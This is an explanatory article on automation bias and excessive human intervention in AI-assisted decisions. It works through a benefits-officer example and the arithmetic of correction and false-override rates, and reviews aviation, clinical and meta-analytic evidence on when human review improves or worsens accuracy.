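# Automation bias and excessive human intervention: setting the balance between AI and human judgment

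## What automation bias, excessive intervention and adaptive AI are

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over other evidence, including evidence that contradicts it. It matters wherever an organisation asks a person to check a machine, as airlines, hospitals and benefit offices do. The person checking can also make the opposite mistake and overturn correct output. Excessive intervention is human involvement that makes results worse than leaving the AI alone, or whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

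Take a benefits officer who decides applications for housing support. An AI system reads each form and its supporting documents, then recommends granting or refusing the application, with a line of reasons. The officer signs the decision and may change it first. Any one application can end in four ways:

| | Officer accepts the recommendation | Officer changes it |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | A correct decision stands | A correct decision becomes a wrong one |
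| AI was wrong | A wrong decision stands | The officer corrects the error |

When the officer decides a case, she knows which column of the table it falls in but not which row. Often nobody finds out the row unless the applicant appeals, and people who received money by mistake have little reason to appeal.

The correction rate, c, is the share of the AI's errors that she corrects. The false override rate, w, is the share of the AI's correct outputs that she wrongly changes. An override is any decision to change or reject what the AI recommended or did, so a raw count of overrides mixes good ones with bad. If the output is a sum of money rather than a yes or no, she can also replace one wrong sum with another, which is an override but corrects nothing.

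### Accepting output that is wrong

The term automation bias comes from aviation research of the 1990s, when computers in airliners had begun to calculate routes and diagnose faults. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of these aircraft in flight scenarios where they could make errors in using the automation. The researchers used the term for errors that arise when automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The term now also appears in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses.

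*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the same line of research, separates two kinds of error. A person makes a commission error by following an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Suppose the benefits system reads a yearly salary as a monthly one and recommends refusal. The payslip in the file shows the mistake, but the officer refuses the claim anyway. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, the system raises no warning about a forged tenancy agreement, and the officer does not check the signature, though they once would have. Omission errors are harder to find in the records afterwards because there was no alert to accept or dismiss.

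Neither error means that the aid did more harm than good. In one of Skitka's experiments, students on a simulated flight task handled more events correctly with a monitoring aid than without one, but they missed more of the events that the aid failed to announce.

Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, is poor monitoring of a system that the person believes is reliable. A complacent officer never opens the payslip. An officer who opens it, sees that the figures disagree and still accepts the system's figure shows automation bias without complacency. The two overlap enough that some researchers treat them as one phenomenon.

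The resulting behaviour, accepting AI output that is wrong, is called over-reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that it is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that someone may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. A staff survey about trust will therefore not measure how often staff accept wrong output.

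Even the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because it suggests a cause. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warned that the word may lead organisations to choose ineffective remedies, because they tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause of behaviour that looks over-reliant. For example, an officer who has four minutes per application, or no access to the payslips, will accept wrong recommendations however sceptical she is, so training her to be more sceptical would not help.

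### Overturning output that is right

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is known to perform better than the person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion* and identified one cause. Their participants chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. The researchers suggest that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after the same mistake.

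Aversion is an attitude, while excessive intervention is judged by its results, and either can occur without the other. A department that refuses to buy a better system shows aversion without intervening in any decision. An officer who likes the system may still overturn correct recommendations because she is too sure of her own reading of a case, or because her manager takes a high override count as a sign of diligence. Her involvement can be excessive even if she never makes a wrong override. If she spends twenty minutes on each application of a type the system almost never gets wrong, and changes nothing, applicants wait longer for the same decision.

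The same officer can fail in both ways. Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 applications. The officer corrects two of the ten errors (c = 20 per cent) and overturns nine of the 90 correct recommendations (w = 10 per cent). This leaves 17 wrong decisions, where the AI alone would have made ten. She may overrule the system when an applicant's story seems thin but accept its recommendations on routine-looking files without checking them, and those are the files with the misread payslips.

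A single measure of human involvement is therefore not enough. Telling this officer to be more sceptical would probably raise both c and w, and telling her to trust the system would lower both. She needs to get better at telling right output from wrong, which is how Raees and Papangelis describe appropriate reliance. Researchers accordingly measure it with two numbers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a scheme in which participants record their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. Relative AI-reliance is how often people who began wrong switch after receiving correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who began right keep their answer after receiving wrong advice. A person can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

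### Bainbridge's ironies, and misuse and disuse

Concern about automation bias is older than the term. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plants and flight decks, whose designers often regarded the human operator as unreliable and automated as much as they could. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and also has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

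Bainbridge argues that this arrangement undermines both monitoring and taking over. Skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has been monitoring may be inexperienced by the time they have to take over. They usually have to do so because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than average. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who must step in suddenly has no time to do this. On monitoring, she cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

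The most troubling of Bainbridge's ironies is that the owner installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. The operator cannot redo the computer's calculations in real time and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make those decisions, there is little reason to think it is good enough to check them. She called the checking an impossible task. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) makes the same point about AI, and gives medical diagnosis as one example of people overseeing a system meant to overcome their own imperfections.

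Bainbridge based the argument on industrial experience and other people's studies. It is strongest where the person and the machine have the same information and the decision follows rules that someone can write down in full. It applies less to the benefits officer, who can telephone the applicant and learn things the system doesn't have. But she can still lose practice, so her office also faces Bainbridge's final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

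Bainbridge also knew of the opposite failure. At one plant, management had to be present on the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified both failures. They defined use as voluntarily turning automation on or off, misuse as over-relying on it, and disuse as neglecting or under-using it. They linked disuse above all to false alarms: if the dangerous condition is rare, even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms, and people stop listening. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of misuse and one of disuse. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene, while some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

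Parasuraman and Riley's fourth category is abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on human performance. The operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation, which encourages misuse and disuse by operators. An example would be an agency that installs a recommender and gives each officer 200 files a day to approve. Excessive intervention overlaps with disuse but is broader, because it also covers a manager who orders a full review of every output when the review adds nothing. That case has no obvious place in the 1997 scheme.

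### Why involve a person

Bainbridge still expected people to remain in automated systems for reasons other than efficiency, one being that "the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component". In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify more roles for people, including correcting errors, fitting a decision to the situation, serving as a backstop when the system fails, protecting the dignity of the person affected and being accountable.

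Organisations usually say they keep a person involved in AI-assisted decisions to improve accuracy. The strongest version of this claim is complementarity, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. A more specific reason is that the person may have information the system lacks. For example, an officer may learn by telephone that an applicant left a violent partner last week, which no document records.

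Some questions also depend on values rather than facts, such as how much hardship counts as exceptional. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes judgments about justice and fairness in the overseer's work. Accountability is another reason to involve a person, since somebody should have to answer for a refusal, but this reason holds only if that person has the time and authority to decide otherwise. The paper warns of an illusion of control when people are given responsibility without the power to prevent harm. A separate reason is acceptance, since an applicant may take a refusal better from someone who has listened and can explain it.

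How much human involvement is too much depends on why the person is involved. If the officer is there for accuracy, then c and w, together with the AI's own error rate, show whether she improves it. If she is there so that applicants get a hearing, some delay and even some lost accuracy may be acceptable, though the agency should say how much. The table of four outcomes works less well for questions of value, because it assumes that somebody can say what the right output was.

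### The roles a person can have

The officer in the example approves each output, and nothing takes effect until she signs. The agency could instead have her decide with advice, working through the application herself and treating the recommendation as one more document in the file. It could let the system issue decisions while she monitors them with the power to stop it. Or it could have her audit afterwards, sampling last month's decisions, reopening the wrong ones and asking for changes to the system. The later she gets involved, the more cases she can cover, and the more mistakes reach applicants before anyone sees them. Deciding with advice can also turn into approval without anyone choosing it, because the queue is long.

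Researchers have made finer scales, a tradition that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to a ten-level scale Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, and names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point. An approver has less to do than the benefits officer, because the agent asks only when it is stuck, when the risk is high or when the user has told it to ask. An observer has only activity logs and an emergency off switch. The framework lists keeping approvers from losing interest and giving "meaningless approvals" as an unsolved problem.

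One system may need several of these people at once. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce risk, and divide it into layers. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient does real-time oversight. A developer who monitors accuracy across many patients and retrains the model does systemic oversight, and a compliance officer may order the retraining. If the error rate gradually rises by one case in a hundred, the developer may easily see the change even though the radiologist may not notice it.

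### Systems that change

An adaptive AI is a system whose model changes during use as it learns from new data. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) gives algorithmic trading and some fraud detection as examples, and contrasts them with systems such as credit-scoring models, which apply a fixed set of relationships between variables. Many generative models, which produce text or images, are also fixed, because the developer trains them beforehand and they do not update during use. When a chatbot seems to remember last week's conversation, it is usually because the software around the model gives it stored notes.

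A model that is fixed in use may not stay stable for long. Providers often replace their generative models, so an agency that uses one over the internet may find a different model behind the same product from one month to the next. A model can also lose accuracy without being changed. If rents rise or the government rewrites the eligibility rules, a recommender that learned from older applications becomes less accurate. Drift is the general term for a change over time in the data or the system that alters the accuracy of the output.

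An adaptive system learns from its reviewers' decisions. If the officer wrongly overrides a fixed model, the mistake affects only one application. In an adaptive system, the same override also affects how the model handles later applications, as does every error she accepts, so these systems need their own controls. Some systems fall between the two. Lanzolla and colleagues report that investigators at the stock exchange Nasdaq record whether each alert about suspicious trading was genuine. Developers then use those findings to recalibrate the system when they choose.

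Every kind of change makes some of what the officer has learned about the system out of date. After six months, she knows that it misreads payslips from one large employer. An update then fixes the fault, but she keeps checking those payslips and has no reason yet to look for new errors the update introduced.

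## Measuring whether human review improves the result

To find out whether its officer improves on the system's recommendations, the benefits office needs to know how often she is right alone, how often the AI is right alone, and how often she is right when using the AI. If it only compares her work with and without the system, it may see that she improves but miss that the recommendations were more accurate before she changed them.

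The office could take a batch of old applications for which it now knows the right answers and divide them among its officers, some working with the AI's recommendation and some without. No officer should see the same file twice, because she may remember it, and each should have as much time per file as on a normal day. The office can also measure how the AI performs alone, with no extra staff time, if it records every recommendation before anyone opens the file.

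That figure goes out of date when the model changes. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) design tests for job candidates who may use an AI. They first measure how well a candidate would score by handing in the AI's own answer. They argue that testers should measure the strongest low-effort strategy, rather than just the simplest one, and measure it again whenever the model changes. For the benefits office, the fair comparison is therefore with the best version of the system it could run unattended.

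### The arithmetic for yes-or-no decisions

Call the AI's accuracy a. In a yes-or-no decision, changing a wrong answer always makes it right and changing a right answer always makes it wrong. The AI is right in a share a of cases, and the officer leaves 1 − w of those alone. It is wrong in the other 1 − a, and she corrects a share c of those. Adding the two gives:

accuracy after review = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

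Review improves on the AI alone only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. If a is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its errors she corrects, and w is the share of its right answers she makes wrong, then (1 − a)c must exceed aw, so w must be below c(1 − a)/a.

Suppose the system handles 1,000 applications with a = 90 per cent, and the officer has c = 40 per cent and w = 5 per cent. The AI gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The officer corrects 40 of the wrong answers but changes 45 of the right ones to wrong, so the number of correct decisions falls from 900 to 895. The total falls because there are nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, and she changes wrong answers at only eight times the rate at which she changes right ones.

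The more accurate the AI, the fewer wrong overrides she can afford. With c fixed at 40 per cent:

| AI accuracy (a) | Break-even false override rate (w) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 10% |
| 90% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

A quicker check is to count how many overrides were right. Whenever the officer accepts a recommendation, the pair and the AI give the same answer, so any difference between them comes from the overrides. Review helps if more than half of the overrides are right, and here only 40 of 85 were. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a version of this rule for cases where the AI is more accurate than the person and the final decision never departs from an answer they both gave. In those cases, the pair is more accurate than either alone exactly when the person is right in more than half of the disagreements where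 the final decision follows the person.

The office can therefore compare the pair with the AI by establishing the truth for only the 85 overridden applications, though it needs a sample of the accepted ones to estimate a and c. With 85 overrides, chance could shift the balance between good and bad ones by about 18 either way, so a net loss of five may be bad luck. At these rates, the office would need roughly 13,000 applications to distinguish the loss from chance.

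Campagner and colleagues also give counts from seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The counts yield these rates:

| Task | AI alone | Clinician alone | Together | c | w | Break-even w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% | 76% | 77% | 66.3% | 20.0% | 16.3% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 70% | 59% | 66% | 28.6% | 17.3% | 12.2% |
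| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 83% | 73% | 78% | 48.6% | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Inflammatory lesions, endoscopy | 81% | 78% | 80% | 39.4% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 79% | 88% | 85.9% | 11.2% | 24.6% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 80% | 83% | 84% | 62.8% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 73% | 77% | 80% | 41.8% | 5.5% | 15.5% |

The endoscopists who looked for colorectal lesions had almost the same c and w as the benefits officer in the worked example. Her review lowered accuracy, but theirs raised it by seven points over the AI alone because their AI was right only 73 per cent of the time. The knee radiologists caught a much higher share of the AI's errors, two-thirds, but still did worse than the AI because they also overturned a fifth of its correct answers. The researchers simulated the AI in five of the seven tasks, so the accuracies in the table do not show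 how good medical AI is.

The break-even table holds c at 40 per cent, but c may fall as a system improves, because the errors that remain can be harder to see. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 801 untrained people could tell if pairs of photographs showed the same person. Most were pairs that commercial face recognition algorithms would wrongly match. The reviewers missed under 10 per cent of the false matches that occur at looser settings, but over 20 per cent of those that still occur at a much stricter setting. Their miss rate also varied nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy, so an organisation can't use a figure for c from a different product.

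The same reviewers failed to recognise a third of the genuine matches. Edakoth and colleagues had picked difficult matches, and three-quarters of the pairs in the test were false, which may have made the reviewers suspicious. But at a checkpoint where nearly every match is genuine, reviewers who wrongly rejected matches at even a small fraction of that rate would spoil more decisions than they could correct.

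### Unequal errors and the cost of reviewing

Counting correct decisions gives every error the same weight, but a wrongful refusal may leave someone homeless, while a wrongful grant costs the office money. For example, a wrongful refusal might do three times the harm of a wrongful grant. If the officer's 40 corrections all reverse wrongful refusals and her 45 bad overrides are all wrongful grants, she prevents 120 units of harm and causes 45. If her corrections all reverse wrongful grants and her bad overrides are all wrongful refusals, she prevents 40 units and causes 135. The office should therefore calculate c and w separately for recommendations to grant and recommendations to refuse.

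Reviewing also takes time. Let B be the average benefit of a correction, L the average loss from a spoiled answer and k the time needed to review one case, all measured in hours of staff time. Review is worthwhile if (1 − a)cB is greater than awL + k. Suppose the office counts a correction as a gain of ten hours and a spoiled answer as a loss of three. Over the 1,000 applications, the officer's corrections gain 400 hours and her mistakes lose 135. Reviewing each file for ten minutes takes 167 hours, which leaves a net gain of 98. At twenty minutes per file, review takes 333 hours and results in a net loss of 68.

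*Counting the Bandages* (2026) sets up a small version of this problem, with AI models as the reviewers. The models checked short financial briefs, each containing nine figures, and were told that a lookup takes three minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking every figure takes 27 minutes, so it saves time only if the error rate per brief is above 27/600, or 4.5 per cent. That threshold assumes that checking catches every error. If a reviewer caught only 40 per cent of errors, the error rate would have to be above 11 per cent to justify the same effort.

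*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews in the American food assistance programme, assuming that failed checks take time too. When reviewers corrected 60 per cent of the real errors that the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing only flagged cases. When reviewers corrected all of them, 21 did. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised those numbers to 24 and 27, because people could then find errors that the AI had missed.

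### What the experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) provide the largest body of evidence on whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone, in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported results for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

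Human–AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So the AI usually helped the person, but on average the pairs did not show complementarity.

Human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better partner alone at choosing between set options (g = −0.27). They did better at creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but that estimate is based on only 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval includes zero, so it is weak evidence of a gain. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

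Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more. When the person was better, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for two tasks and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment. They did not test this, but the clinical data fit the same pattern, because the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI in all three tasks where the pair outperformed both.

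The average does not reliably predict the result in any particular workplace. Results varied greatly between experiments, most used tasks built by the researchers, and in over 95 per cent of the systems the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Tests found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the 0.64 may be too high, but found none in the comparison with the better partner.

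Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice, and only ten of the 74 had conditions that told participants the right answer afterwards. Where participants got AI explanations without this feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). Where they got both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), though its interval included zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the contrast. The contrast is still a reason to test officers who have worked with a system for some months as well as newcomers.

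### Whether the pattern has held since 2023

The age of the evidence is a bigger worry. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* mostly covers systems older than today's generative models, and as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, it found no overall effect for studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. The same team's successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), covers only generative AI. It draws 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18).

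Only 171 of those effect sizes apply to the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, with small human audits. Removing outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20 but did not reverse it. Human-AI pairs did better when they divided the work, although the analysis can't show that the division was the cause.

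In some studies, people assisted by a model have done much worse than the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, while the model alone scored 16 points above the unassisted group. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people trying to detect lies were right 76 per cent of the time, even though they had predictions from a model that was right 90 per cent of the time. The clinical evidence is thin, however. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies, and people working with the AI beat the AI alone in some comparisons but not in others.

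The best evidence against the pattern comes from a study in which people discussed questions with an AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Working alone, people got 55.5 per cent right, GPT-4o got 71 per cent and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B got 39 per cent. People who discussed the questions with either model did better than they or the model did alone, and they improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to a second dataset, in which 1,621 people received the AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, those people did worse than people working without it.

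A benefits officer reading a recommendation is much closer to the second group. It is also unclear whether the conversational gain would hold with current models, because both models in the study date from 2024 and left plenty of errors for people to correct.

People and AI can have complementary knowledge that is wasted when the AI acts as an adviser. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that statistically combining diagnoses from physicians and language models gave better results than either group alone. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions in ten datasets. When the AI contradicted a person and was right, the person switched only 34 per cent of the time. The researchers then calculated how accurate decisions would have been if the person and the AI had answered independently and a second person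 had settled disagreements. This method was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 points overall, but it needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

### Two standards of success

An organisation can require people working with AI to outperform the AI alone, or only to do no worse than people working without it. In the fake hotel review task, people working with AI scored 69 per cent. This falls short of the first standard, since the AI alone scored 73 per cent, but easily meets the second, since people alone scored 55 per cent.

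If an organisation could lawfully and safely let the AI decide alone, and keeps a person involved to improve accuracy, the person and the AI together should be more accurate than the AI alone. If they are not, the review is not improving accuracy and may be reducing it, so the organisation should change the review or stop it. It should also check that the two together are more accurate than the person alone, since otherwise it could drop the AI.

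The weaker standard fits decisions that the AI may not or should not make alone, for example because the law forbids it or because the applicant is entitled to a hearing. The choice is then between a person with the AI and a person without it, so the organisation needs to know that the AI does not make people's decisions worse. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend this comparison for high-stakes work in which people might prevent rare but very costly errors, though that argument needs evidence that people do prevent such errors.

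The weaker standard is easy to pass, so offices may be tempted to use it where it doesn't belong. An office that relies on it should still publish the AI's accuracy on its own. In the hotel example, the human decision lowers accuracy by four points, and the people who run the scheme need that number to decide whether a hearing is worth the loss.

The office should choose the standard and the measure before it sees the results, because the measure can change the conclusion about whether review helps. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) concerns experts who mark brief disturbances in sleep recordings. With AI help, they typically were not more accurate than the AI alone at marking individual disturbances, but they were often more accurate on the total counts that matter clinically.

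### When the right answer is disputed or unknown

All of this assumes somebody can establish the right answer. If experts could do so but haven't, the office can ask a panel to decide the cases without seeing the recommendation or the officer's decision. Where the panel splits, the office should report a range. Suppose the panel finds that 30 of the 85 overrides were right and 35 wrong, and can't agree on the other 20. The net effect of the officer's overrides is then between 25 fewer correct decisions and 15 more, so the office can't yet tell whether her review improves the result.

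Sometimes the decision itself prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right. For example, nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have kept up the rent. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, handle the same problem in bail hearings by randomising which cases come with an AI recommendation. Planting known mistakes among real cases, called seeded errors, also gives the office some cases where it is certain of the answer.

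Written work seldom has a single right answer, but people can rate it without knowing who wrote it. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 healthcare professionals rated explanations about end-of-life care for medical validity. An estimated 85 per cent of the physician-revised AI drafts scored at least 4, compared with 65 per cent of texts by physicians alone and 53 per cent of texts by the AI alone. Such ratings measure readers' approval, and a fluent text may score well despite a factual error, so someone should check the facts separately.

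On questions of value such as exceptional hardship, even a unanimous panel shows only what its members think. Ibrahim and colleagues note that over-reliance is harder to detect in such areas and may matter more. The office can still give the same file to several officers, with and without the system's recommendation, and check how much the recommendation changes their decisions and whether they can give reasons for them. If officers who disagree widely on their own all adopt the system's answer when they see it, the system is in effect setting hardship policy, and the people responsible for that policy should decide whether they want it to.

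## Why people accept wrong AI output, and how often

The benefits office can measure its officer's correction rate, but to raise it, the office needs to know why the rate is low. Researchers have proposed several causes, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### The flight-simulation experiments

The early experiments took place in simulated cockpits, where researchers could control when the automation failed. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, simulated an engine fire and gave some pilots an automated checklist that advised shutting down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of these pilots shut down the wrong engine, but so did a quarter of those with a traditional checklist, so not all of these errors can be attributed to the automation.

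In the later study that gave automation bias its usual definition, Mosier and colleagues exposed airline pilots to a false engine-fire warning while the other engine indicators were normal. Every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down. Afterwards, pilots tended to remember confirming signs that had not been there. A benefits officer who says she checked a file before accepting the recommendation may also be sincerely mistaken, so her account is poor evidence that she checked.

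Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, used students instead of pilots and added a comparison group without automation. Both groups watched a set of gauges while doing other flight tasks, and one also had an aid that announced important changes. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

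Students in a laboratory have little at stake, so neither rate predicts what airline crews or benefits officers do. But the experiment is more informative than many later ones because it had a comparison group. The students who worked without the aid showed that the events were easy to notice, so the aid must have caused most of the omissions.

### Less attention to a system that is usually right

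Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that clinicians are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable and they are at the end of a shift.

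In an eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. At least some of the misses therefore came from not looking, rather than from looking and deferring to the AI. The 32-point drop is a poor guide to ordinary screening, because the experiment had only ten readers and deliberately included many AI errors.

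It is reasonable to pay less attention to a reliable source. If the benefits system errs on one file in 200, an officer who checks all 200 will find no error in 199 of them. But her level of attention depends on the system's overall record, and its errors may cluster in files unlike those it was trained on. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a medical example in which a usually reliable system confidently gives a low estimate of cancer risk for an unfamiliar input, and a busy clinician does not question it.

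So as a system improves, c may fall both because the remaining errors are harder to see and because the person looks less hard for them.

### The cost of checking

Some outputs take seconds to verify and others take an hour. The benefits officer can compare a salary figure with a payslip at a glance. If the system classifies a self-employed applicant's income as stable, she has to read two years of accounts to check. She may catch a wrong salary figure and miss a wrong classification even if she trusts the system equally in both cases.

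*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more to AI output when it is harder to verify. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) notes that most research has linked automation bias to multitasking, but that it also occurs when people have only one task. In those cases, the difficulty of verifying the output may be enough to cause it.

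Sánchez suggests that this difference helps explain why AI has improved results in breast screening and colonoscopy, while a language model did little for physicians working through written cases. A doctor can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis argued in fluent prose takes about as much reasoning as making one. The explanation is plausible, but the trials did not test it, and they differed in many other ways.

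### Anchoring on the first answer seen

Anchoring is the tendency of initial information to pull later judgments towards it. An officer who reads "refuse" before opening the file starts from refusal and looks for reasons to decide otherwise.

Rosbach and colleagues measured this effect in 28 people who work with pathology samples, most of them pathologists with over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

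The researchers then calculated how much the final estimates depended on each source. The participants' own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figures 0.44, so someone who first said 60 per cent and then saw an AI figure of 40 would end up near 50. Under the countdown, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

Moving halfway towards an adviser's estimate is sensible if the adviser is about as good as you are. Worryingly, people still moved towards the AI's figure, though less, when it was further from the truth than their own. The experiment probably overstates the AI's influence, however, because nobody made a second estimate without the AI. A careful pathologist and a good AI both get close to the true percentage, so in many cases a second unaided estimate would also have moved towards the AI's figure.

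The study also counted changes that could matter to a patient. Laboratories need at least 25 per cent tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can lead to a misleading test. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the participant moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 38 were from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right. Average error across all the estimates still fell, because the AI often brought estimates closer to the true value without moving them across the threshold.

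People went from right to wrong equally often with and without the countdown, with 19 cases in each condition. But their final estimates in those cases were further off under time pressure, by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 19 points without it. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that people accept larger errors when hurried.

### Belief in the machine's authority

People may also follow a machine because they think its judgment is better than their own. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found signs of this in a further experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors partly to people not considering other information and partly to a belief that automated aids have superior judgment.

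To isolate that belief, researchers must keep the advice the same and change only its apparent source. Goulas and colleagues did this with 1,339 Greek teachers reviewing grades. The teachers were less likely to correct overly harsh grades when these were labelled as set by an AI. Some press reports stated the opposite.

By contrast, Sánchez reports that in an experiment Gaube and colleagues published in 2021, wrong advice lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. The physicians weren't giving the machine special authority. The two results are compatible if the effect of the label depends on the task. Grading depends partly on standards, and teachers might assume that a machine applies them more evenly than a colleague does, but this explanation is a guess.

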